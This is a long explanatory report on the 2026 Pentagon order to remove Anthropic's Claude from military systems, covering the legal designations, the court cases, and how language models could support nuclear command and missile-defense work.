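# Removing Anthropic's AI models from US nuclear and missile-defense support systems

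## How Claude entered classified military networks and why it was ordered out

In March 2026 Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer of the US Department of Defense, ordered the armed forces to remove all products of the American AI company Anthropic from their systems within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had been running on classified military networks since about the end of 2024. The department, better known as the Pentagon, has also been called the "Department of War" since September 2025, and most of the court papers use that name.

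### Claude and Claude Gov

Claude is a large language model, a system trained on enormous quantities of text to produce language. It can answer questions, summarize documents and write computer code. With access to other software, it can also work as an "agent", carrying out a task of many steps without new instructions at each one. It makes mistakes, some of which come from its training data, and these matter more when nobody is supervising it. On the military networks, Claude mostly did the simpler tasks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes it as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent.

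The commercial version of Claude is poorly suited to classified work because its safeguards may lead it to refuse sensitive material. Anthropic therefore built Claude Gov, a set of models only for national security agencies. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes them as refusing classified material less often, understanding intelligence and defense documents better, and being more skilled with cybersecurity data and with the languages and dialects that matter to these agencies. The announcement gives no measurements to support these claims.

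### The way onto the classified networks

Most customers reach Claude over the internet. Classified networks are closed to the public internet, so someone has to install the model inside them, on hardware and software the government has already inspected and approved. Anthropic relied on Palantir, a data analytics company with a large defense business, for the approved software platform, and on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, for the approved servers that platform ran on.

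Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced a partnership in November 2024. *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (Axios, 2024) reported that Claude was to run on one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems, rated Impact Level 6. Impact levels are the Pentagon's scale for how sensitive a cloud service's data may be. Level 6 covers data up to "secret", one step below top secret, as OODA Loop explained at the time. Few companies had that accreditation, according to the partners' press release, reprinted by TechPowerUp.

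Accounts differ slightly on when the Pentagon approved Anthropic for classified work. Scientific American puts it in late 2024, while Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) ties the approval to a July 2025 contract. The earlier date has better support because it fits both the press release and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits described below. According to the order's undisputed facts, defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov through partners' platforms since March 2025.

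In June 2025 the government also cleared Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover unclassified but controlled information. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement under which Anthropic would build prototypes for military use. The often-quoted $200 million is the most the Pentagon could pay under that agreement, not what it has paid.

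Anthropic's earlier deal with Palantir and Amazon, not the July agreement, appears to explain why Claude was alone on the classified networks. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI won awards of the same size in July, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) records, but their models stayed on unclassified systems. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead to the Palantir connection. German (2026) in effect gives the same reason in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, an article on the firms that supply secure platforms for AI. The Pentagon's own chatbot service, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and soon had more than a million users, but it was only for unclassified work.

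Quality may also have played a part. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an unnamed official conceded that rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications, but this is one person's remark, made during a dispute with Anthropic. Claude was the only large language model *publicly known* to be on those networks, and its monopoly was short. OpenAI announced a classified deal on February 27, 2026, and the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies on May 1, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).

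Claude reached the military in several ways. Some offices used it inside Palantir's software. Others used it under the July 2025 pilot program, for instance to analyze imagery. Defense contractors also sold the government products that had Claude built in or that their programmers had written with its help. An order to remove "Anthropic's products" therefore extended well beyond Anthropic's own contracts.

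### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's customers accept a usage policy that lists what they agree not to do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved in the decision.

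In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon now asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses", with no list of exceptions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the reasons publicly on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but objected that present models are too unreliable to run them. On surveillance, he argued that the law has gaps. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a picture of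 anyone's life. A clause allowing any lawful use would permit this.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's negotiator, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as adding, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." This doesn't fully answer Amodei's point, since the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies and the purchased records are legal to buy. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) also reports a practical objection from officials, who said the military could not argue with a supplier over individual uses, before or after the fact. Michael later declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had expected a call in real time before granting any exception.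 Anthropic denies ever having sought a say in operations.

The dispute was more about who would decide doubtful cases than about whether the Pentagon planned to do either thing. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei in Washington, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential. He refused the terms but offered to help move the military to another supplier without disrupting its operations.

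### From the president's post to the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for no more than six months.

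Civilian agencies acted within days. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI.

The legal paperwork came afterwards. Michael completed a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That same morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On March 5 the Pentagon publicly confirmed the designation (Toropin, 2026) and also notified Congress. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that Hegseth's notice to Congress cited Anthropic's restrictions on the use of its products as a source of the risk.

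### What the designation means, and the two laws behind it

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's goods could open government systems to tampering. It lets the Pentagon refuse to buy from that supplier and keep the supplier's goods out of what other contractors deliver. Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic, with a separate letter for each. The usual worry is that a foreign government will work through a company. When Congress wrote the more recent statute, its examples were the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label.

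The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, and only the Pentagon can use it. It covers purchases for national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, for command of military forces, as an integral part of a weapon, or for similar purposes. Computers that control nuclear forces or direct missile interceptors clearly meet that definition. The law applies only to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also notify Congress.

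The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The heads of other agencies can also use it, and it covers information technology more generally. It defines the risk more broadly too, as sabotage or other manipulation of a product by "any person", not only an adversary, according to the opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). But the supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond before the decision. Hegseth skipped that step under an exception for urgent national security interests. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) objects that nobody facing a real emergency would have kept using the product for another six months.

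Neither law goes as far as Hegseth's post. The notices applied to Pentagon procurements, so a defense contractor could still use Claude for its other customers. Amodei (2026) stressed this in *Where things stand with the Department of War* the day after receiving the notices, and Mayer Brown's lawyers read the rules the same way. Both laws govern whose products may go into a contract, so the Pentagon still had to tell its own offices what to do with copies of Claude that were already installed and in daily use.

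### The March memo and the lawsuits

Davies, the chief information officer, did that in the memo that set the 180-day limit. The district court dates the memo March 5, while CBS News, which obtained a copy, and Anthropic's lawyers both give March 6. March 6 also fits Breaking Defense (2026), where the 180 days end on September 2, compared with August 27 for the six months in Hegseth's post. Senior leaders received the memo on Monday, March 9. A second, nearly identical memo, stamped April 2, moved the deadline to September 29.

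Also on March 9, Anthropic filed two lawsuits. It needed two because Congress sent challenges under the two statutes to different courts. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under § 4713. Anthropic filed its § 3252 challenge in the district court in Northern California, together with its complaints about the two social media posts. It argued that the government had misused security laws to punish it for its statements about AI safety, and it did not ask either court to make the Pentagon keep buying Claude. The California court ruled against the government in August 2026, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation in September.

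## What the March 2026 memo orders

The March memo is a two-page order titled "Removal of Anthropic, PBC Products in DoW Systems". Davies sent it to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands and the directors of the defense agencies, according to *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), a notice to suppliers from General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone. The combatant commands direct US forces in operations, and one of them, Strategic Command, is responsible for the nuclear forces. The defense agencies include the Missile Defense Agency. CBS News obtained and published the memo, Reuters also saw it, and a senior Pentagon official confirmed that it was genuine.

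### What had to go, and from where

Davies told every part of the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes her. That includes ordinary office computers as well as classified networks. She also ordered the products removed from the lists and marketplaces Pentagon offices use to buy technology, which would make it harder for an office to buy Claude again after removing it.

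Davies's reason was that adversaries "can exploit vulnerabilities" in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". She called Anthropic's AI "an unacceptable supply chain risk". As chief information officer, Davies had helped make the policy she was carrying out. A few days earlier, she and the under secretary for acquisition had recommended the designation to Hegseth. The main dispute in the lawsuits became whether Claude posed such a risk.

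Davies's order covers all systems, although Section 3252, one of the two laws behind it, covers only national security systems. This makes little legal difference for the Pentagon's own computers, since a customer can stop using a product without declaring it dangerous, but it matters more for contractors.

Davies had no authority over the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which acted separately on the president's directive and sent Anthropic "stop-work" orders.

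### The missions that come first

Davies told officials to prioritize systems that support critical missions. The Reuters report *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) gives nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense as examples, and CBS News also lists cyber warfare. The two articles and the court's summary of the memo don't name individual systems, such as a particular early-warning network or planning program.

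Alper refers to systems "supporting" critical missions, which is a wide category. Software can support the nuclear mission without any connection to a weapon, for instance by scheduling maintenance or summarizing intelligence about foreign missiles. The priority list is therefore weak evidence of where Claude was running. Davies may have named these missions because she knew people working on them were using Claude, or because a fault there would do the most harm. Her warning about catastrophic risks fits either explanation.

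The memo gave nuclear weapons and missile defense priority for removal, which affected only the order of the work. Any office that wanted to keep Claude had to apply for an exemption, whatever its mission. Neither article reports an earlier deadline for the critical missions, which apparently had the same 180 days as everyone else. Some summaries wrongly describe nuclear weapons and missile defense as exempt, perhaps because Reuters reported the priority and exemption rules in the same short article, under a headline about exemptions.

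### The exemption rule

Only Davies can grant an exemption, and only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". The applicant must be using the product for "mission-critical activities" that are "directly supporting national security operations", have "no viable alternative", and submit a "comprehensive risk mitigation plan" for approval. The plan would presumably cover how the unit would limit the damage if the product failed or someone tampered with it, but neither CBS News nor Reuters describes the required contents. Neither mentions how long an exemption lasts or any way to appeal a refusal.

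This rule conflicts with the priority list. If Claude was in use for these missions, the offices with the most urgent orders to remove it also had the strongest case for keeping it. A nuclear command center is as mission-critical as anything the Pentagon runs, and in early March 2026 a viable alternative to Claude on a classified network would have been hard to name, since OpenAI's classified deal was only a week old.

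The two rules are compatible because priority only determines where the work starts. A command could start first and still finish last if an exemption let it keep the product past the deadline. Exemptions also became harder to justify after the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies on May 1, because an applicant would then have had to explain why none of their models would do.

Who qualifies for an exemption depends largely on what counts as an alternative. If older software or a team of human analysts counts, nearly every office has a slower alternative, and few could qualify. If only another language model of similar quality on the same network counts, many offices could have qualified in March. The word "directly" may exclude others. Suppose engineers use Claude to write code for a missile-defense simulator. On a plain reading, the simulator supports a critical mission, so Claude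 has to be removed early. But writing the simulator's code hardly supports an operation directly, so there may be little hope of an exemption.

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, told Reuters he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". He read the exemption as an admission that most suppliers would struggle to certify they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain.

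President Trump adopted a similar arrangement in June 2026. His National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. It allows strictly limited waivers for pressing needs, Breaking Defense reported. The memorandum names no company, while Davies's order covers Anthropic's products regardless of their terms.

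### What contractors had to do

Davies gave contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage the Pentagon's contracts, 30 days to notify companies of the ban. The companies then had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline. She applied the ban to all contracts with the defense industry and told officials to write it "into all current and future contracts".

As CBS News describes it, the ban covered only a company's work on Pentagon contracts, so it was much narrower than Hegseth's post. The government later conceded in court that it would not terminate contractors for separate dealings with Anthropic, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026). Davies's instruction about "all" contracts still went further than § 3252, because defense contractors also sell the Pentagon many things unrelated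 to national security systems.

The memo is an internal document and doesn't change contract terms. General Atomics told its suppliers to review the memo and comply, but added that nothing in its notice authorized them to depart from the terms of their orders. A standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, imposes a firmer duty by implementing § 4713 designations. According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, the clause requires a contractor to make a reasonable inquiry into its use of the banned product, report any use within three business days of finding it, and submit a mitigation plan within ten. The ban applies to anything the contractor uses to perform the contract, even if the government never receives it.

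Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) found that by July Pentagon offices were sending companies certification forms with different deadlines, scopes and wording, sometimes for contracts that did not contain the relevant clause. Large contractors were drafting their own versions for their suppliers. Some of these let the supplier either certify, after an audit, that it had found no Anthropic products, or declare what it had found and attach a plan to remove it by a fixed date.

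Many of the longer questionnaires cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government, so a careless answer could create legal risk. Before signing, a company had to find out whether its suppliers used Claude. Turner thought it might be difficult even to rule out open-source code from Anthropic. Mayer Brown advised companies to document any extra labor or delay, because the government might owe them compensation.

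### The April memo and the new deadline

Accounts differ on whether the March memo dates from March 5 or March 6. The difference moves its deadline by only a day, and it stopped mattering when Davies issued the second memo with a new 180-day period.

That memo went unreported for more than three months, until Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) compared the two memos. Because the new 180 days run from April 2, the deadline is 27 days later, on September 29. An official website for reporting compliance confirms that date. The one key difference in wording is that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". With so little else changed, the priority list and the exemption rule very probably carried over, although Breaking Defense doesn't quote either.

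| Order | Date | Notice to contractors due | Removal due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | February 27 | none set | August 27 |
| March memo | March 6 | April 5 | September 2 |
| April memo | April 2 | May 2 | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory letter | July 9 | none set | September 1 |

The notice dates are 30 days from each memo, and the one for April assumes that Davies kept that rule.

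In practice, notices went out more slowly. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on May 21, nearly three weeks after the second notice period would have ended. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on July 9. It asked them to report any use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and to remove them by September 1, four weeks early, to leave time for paperwork and contract changes. A company that first learned of the ban from this letter had 54 days to comply, compared with about 150 under Davies's schedule. The letter suggests that the laboratory had told some contractors earlier. General Atomics knew by April, when it was still passing on the older wording about an "unacceptable supply chain risk".

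### Why Davies issued a second memo

Breaking Defense reports no reason for the second memo, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment before publication. The most likely explanation is the injunction in the California lawsuit, but this is an inference from the timing and wording.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred the government from carrying out the § 3252 designation and the two directives that Trump and Hegseth had posted. She delayed her order for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency stay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The order therefore took effect on April 2, the date stamped on the second memo. The government appealed that day but did not ask for an emergency stay.

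The terms of the injunction also fit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) left the Pentagon free to do anything it could lawfully have done on February 27, before the two posts. It could stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers, but it could not enforce the § 3252 designation. Without the words "an unacceptable supply chain risk," an order to remove Claude looks less like enforcement of that designation and more like a customer's decision to change suppliers.

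Lin also required the government to report by April 6 on the steps it had taken to comply, which gave the Pentagon a reason to replace the March memo quickly. In her August ruling, she counted that memo among the documents that put the designation into effect. If the injunction prompted the rewrite, the extra 27 days may have resulted from putting a new date on the same text rather than from a request by the armed forces for more time.

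The § 4713 designation fits this explanation less well. It is also a finding of supply chain risk, but the injunction did not affect it, and on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. Davies could have kept the phrase and relied on § 4713, so dropping it was perhaps more cautious than the injunction required. The designation also mattered for the contractors, because a ban on what they use in their own work goes beyond the Pentagon's choice of supplier and needs a legal basis. In July, Mayer Brown identified the § 4713 designation as the one still in force.

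The September 29 deadline remained in place after Lin's final ruling of August 27. Two weeks after that ruling, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon still expected to finish the classified part of the work on time. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25, four days before the deadline.

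## Nuclear and missile-defense systems, and where a language model could fit

Each mission on Davies's priority list depends on many separate systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems for nuclear forces alone. These make up the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network, which warns of an attack, connects the president with advisers and carries orders to the forces. A language model has no obvious use in much of this equipment, which handles sensor readings or short coded messages, but it has many uses for the staffs around the equipment, who spend their days reading, writing, planning and programming.

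### From warning to launch

The designers of NC3 had to meet two competing requirements: nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how the network would handle a hypothetical Russian first strike.

The first warning would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket launch. Ground radars, such as the one at Clear in Alaska, would then pick up the missiles. A warning system combines the satellite and radar data to assess whether an attack is under way. Using two independent sources that work on different physical principles is known as "dual phenomenology". Sunlight glinting off a cloud may cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but it won't produce a matching radar echo.

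Officials then hold a scripted series of conferences. An initial conference assesses the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference connects the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command. In 1979 a training-tape error at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, triggered an initial conference, but the participants did not escalate to a missile attack conference.

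The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Military leaders can advise but cannot overrule the decision, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*. The president chooses from prepared war plans in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide keeps nearby, or asks Strategic Command for an alternative if there is time. The president uses codes on a card to prove their identity.

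The Pentagon's command center and Strategic Command then turn the decision into emergency action messages, short encrypted codes for the bombers, submarines and missile silos. They send these by several routes at once, including aircraft whose very-low-frequency radio can reach submerged submarines. Crews check each message against sealed codes they hold, and two people must act together to carry it out. Most US nuclear weapons also have electronic locks that open only with an authorized code.

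Missiles launched from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the US coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

Computers have helped with the warning step since the 1950s. Early systems filtered cluttered radar returns, and by the 1970s satellites used automated recognition to pick out missile plumes. Newer machine-learning software might better distinguish missiles from space debris or reflections. This software learns from sensor readings and produces a classification or probability, whereas a language model works mainly with text and would be slower and harder to test for this job.

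A language model is even less suited to transmitting and executing launch orders. An order has to arrive exactly as the president gave it, but a language model generates likely wording, which can differ from one run to the next. The locks and the two-person rule also deliberately slow the process to give people a last chance to notice a mistake, and faster software would defeat that purpose.

During the conferences and the president's decision, a language model could summarize the intelligence that helps officers interpret an ambiguous warning, or compare the prepared options. But in a ten-minute emergency, people would have little time to check its output. The model fits better in the months beforehand, when staff write the plans and assess the other side's forces.

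NC3 systems also have to meet an unusually strict standard. The Pentagon certifies its main warning and nuclear communications satellites through a formal process meant to ensure they perform exactly as intended, without ambiguity, even under attack. The detailed rules are classified. Hays asks how the Pentagon could give the same assurance for AI tools that merge sensor data or support decisions, and finds that the technology is advancing faster than answers to that question.

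### From launch detection to intercept

Missile defense uses many of the same sensors, along with interceptors meant to hit the incoming warhead. Defenders have about half an hour to stop an intercontinental missile. Its rocket burns for roughly three to five minutes, the warhead coasts through space for 20 minutes or more, and it then falls through the atmosphere in about a minute. The main US defense against such missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, is designed to hit the warhead while it is coasting.

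Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, described the main systems to a House subcommittee in April 2026. The steps overlap in practice because radars keep tracking a warhead until the end.

| Step | What happens | Main US systems |
|---|---|---|
| Launch detection | Infrared sensors pick up the burning rocket | Missile-warning satellites |
| Tracking | Radars measure the missile's position again and again, and software predicts its path | Upgraded Early Warning Radars, AN/TPY-2 radars, Sea-Based X-band Radar |
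| Discrimination | Software separates the warhead from decoys and debris | Long Range Discrimination Radar, AN/TPY-2 radars |
| Fire control | Software works out which interceptor to use, when to launch it and where to aim | Midcourse Defense ground system, Aegis on ships, THAAD on land |
| Intercept | The interceptor steers into the target | Ground-based interceptors, Standard Missile-3, THAAD interceptors |

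A software network named C2BMC (Command and Control, Battle Management and Communications) connects the steps. It lets sensors and weapons share data even if they were not designed to work together, so a ship can fire at a missile that its own radar cannot yet detect. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *A Discussion On Missile Defense Transcript* (2025), Timothy McRae, an official at the agency, describes a test in which a satellite sensor tracked a hypersonic target, C2BMC passed the data to the Aegis system, and Aegis carried out a simulated engagement.

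The ground-based interceptors wait in silos and rely mostly on a separate ground system. According to Collins (2026), this system monitors the interceptors' condition, plans the engagement, assigns interceptors to targets and sends them updates in flight. THAAD and Aegis have their own software. THAAD intercepts shorter-range missiles, and Aegis mostly defends ships, bases and allies.

The agency and the armed forces release this software in numbered builds, such as THAAD System Build 4, and test it before troops use it. They can still change it quickly. Over the preceding year, the agency delivered 15 software updates to Aegis ships, using lessons from fighting in the Red Sea and the defense of Israel. Collins does not mention operating systems, programming languages or commercial components, so his testimony does not show whether any of this code came from a language model.

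Running a language model inside the chain would make little sense. A long-range warhead travels at about seven kilometers per second, so it would move 14 kilometers if a model took two seconds to write a sentence. The tracking software has to update its estimates continually and attach a reliable margin of error to each. Engineers can measure how often this software fails in thousands of simulated attacks. They could test a language model the same way, but they would gain little by using a slow, general tool for a narrow calculation.

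Missile defense may still involve other kinds of AI. The agency has experimented with machine learning to tell missiles apart from surrounding clutter. The Next Generation Interceptor, due in 2030, is meant to engage several objects on its own because there is no time for a person to steer it. An official who talks about "AI in missile defense" may mean this kind of software, so such a statement is not evidence that Claude or any other language model had a role.

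### The work around the weapons

Intelligence analysis is the clearest use for a language model. Analysts follow foreign missile programs through satellite imagery and through test reports, intercepted communications and technical papers in several languages. A model can translate and summarize this material and find reports that mention the same rocket engine. It may miss something or invent a detail, but an analyst who has the originals can check its output against them.

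Planning and exercises also involve a lot of writing, including scenarios, orders and reports on lessons learned. A language model could draft an imaginary opponent's moves or check a plan against the rules it has to follow. The Missile Defense Agency reorganized its exercise staff in October 2025 so that its exercises would support the combatant commands' actual war plans, and mistakes in that work could affect how troops prepare.

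A more modest use for a language model is in maintenance. Collins reported that the agency had put two applications on a classified network to show which missile-defense, missile-warning and space-monitoring equipment is ready for use and to predict repairs. Collins doesn't say whether either application uses a language model. One could turn technicians' notes, which contain much of the relevant history, into data for forecasting when a part will fail. The forecasting itself is a statistical problem, for which a language model isn't the natural choice.

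When a language model is used for simulation and programming, its output can end up much closer to the weapons. The United States relies on computer simulations to judge whether its aging warheads would still work, and missile-defense engineers simulate attacks they could never stage in full. A language model can write the code for such simulations, look for errors in it and explain old programs whose authors have retired. It can do the same for the operational software of a radar or command center. The code it writes stays in use even if someone later removes the model.

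Kahn, the former Pentagon official, draws the line between support and weapon control at "effectors", the parts of a system that act on the physical world. She told Scientific American in March 2026 that Claude had no connection to them and so could not issue a weapon command. This test is useful because it depends on how engineers have connected the software, which an inspector can check. It is less useful for judging how much harm a mistake could do.

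Collins's agency assessed the placement of another AN/TPY-2 radar in Eastern Europe and gave US commanders in the Middle East data for arranging their defenses. Neither task involves launching anything, but if a language model helped with such a study and introduced an error that nobody caught, the error could leave a gap in the defenses for months. Code that a model wrote for a fire-control system could likewise affect an interceptor, even though the model itself is not connected to it.

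### What US law and policy require

US law does not prohibit AI in nuclear command. In the main provision, Section 1638 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists three things to protect: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. It is a statement of policy, so it sets no penalties and requires no particular test.

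In the same section, Congress encouraged using AI to secure communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient, and model how nuclear weapons function. It added that particular care was necessary to keep these tools from making the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

The executive branch's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, contains a broader promise to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments the president receives. The promise doesn't define what the person in the loop has to do, so it could technically be met by someone who reads an AI summary and forwards it or by someone who checks every line against the original reports.

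In February 2026, as the dispute with Anthropic was nearing a crisis, a senior defense official gave The Washington Post a narrower assurance. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, the official said that a person still had to be involved whenever the United States decided whether to use nuclear weapons, and that officials were not considering leaving that choice to AI. The assurance covers the decision itself but not the work of informing it. The official may only have been giving a short answer to a question about launches, so the wording is weak evidence of a change in policy.

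Another rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons in general and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The phrase also has to cover missile defense, where a person may approve an engagement but can't guide the interceptor through its last seconds.

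Congress has been considering a firmer rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The bill would also require operators of autonomous weapons to have a way to intervene, and create a register of failures and near misses. The bill had not become law by mid-October. By then only the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

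The committee's prohibition would leave nearly all support work unaffected. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would go further and ban AI from nuclear targeting, which includes a good deal of planning done long before any crisis. The committee did not adopt that ban, which could have covered a language model that only helped an analyst describe a possible target, depending on how officials defined "targeting".

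### What the two organizations plan

General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said AI would remain subordinate to human authority, repeating the 2022 promise about a human in the loop. He also said the command needed data scientists and advanced AI platforms on networks at several levels of classification, which suggests that its use of AI was still at an early stage.

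Cotton saw opportunities to move toward "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". This goes beyond office work, although he didn't specify which parts of the architecture or which kind of AI. At the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI among the technologies the Pentagon was integrating while it replaced its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

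The Missile Defense Agency's plans are more specific. Collins (2025) told the Senate in May that the agency was adopting modern digital frameworks, models and tools. By April 2026 he reported that it was "embedding Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning across the kill web", the network of sensors, command systems and weapons. The aim was to use weapons and other resources better during large attacks that come in several waves. Defenders must then decide which interceptor to fire at which missile while keeping enough for the next wave. This is mainly a mathematical optimization problem, so the AI is probably not a language model.

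Collins also described using AI tools for the agency's "battlefield and boardroom processes". A language model would fit most easily into the boardroom processes, which are presumably contracts, reviews and administration. Collins testified on April 15, about six weeks after Davies's March memo, and he mentioned neither Anthropic nor any other AI supplier in his written statement.

Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield for the United States, will probably increase demand for both kinds of AI. Its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in February 2026 that AI and autonomy would "change how we deploy and use our weapons". Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026) reports that her office also saw AI as a way to make the project affordable.

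These statements show that both organizations wanted AI in support work and that the Missile Defense Agency also wanted it closer to the weapons. They don't show which products either organization used. Most of the evidence about what Claude did for these missions comes from other sources.

### How a summary could affect a nuclear decision

Hays's imagined crisis begins before any missile is launched, with intelligence reports that Russia is dispersing its mobile missiles and US satellites detecting heat that might come from launch preparations. A language model might condense 40 reports on the dispersal into one page for Strategic Command and leave out a remark that the Russian units had scheduled an exercise for that week. The officers who read the page would then go into the first conference more inclined to believe that an attack was coming. If another ambiguous signal arrived, they would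 have only minutes to reconsider.

The two-sensor rule would not catch this mistake, because it applies to sensor data, and the sensors in this example are working properly. A second summary by the same model might not catch it either, because it could have the same omission, and the agreement between the two summaries would look like independent confirmation.

People may also trust the summary too much. Kahn studies this tendency of operators to leave too much to a machine, known as "automation bias". It is likely to be worse when they are tired or short of time. Readers also have good reason to stop checking the originals once the summaries have been right for months.

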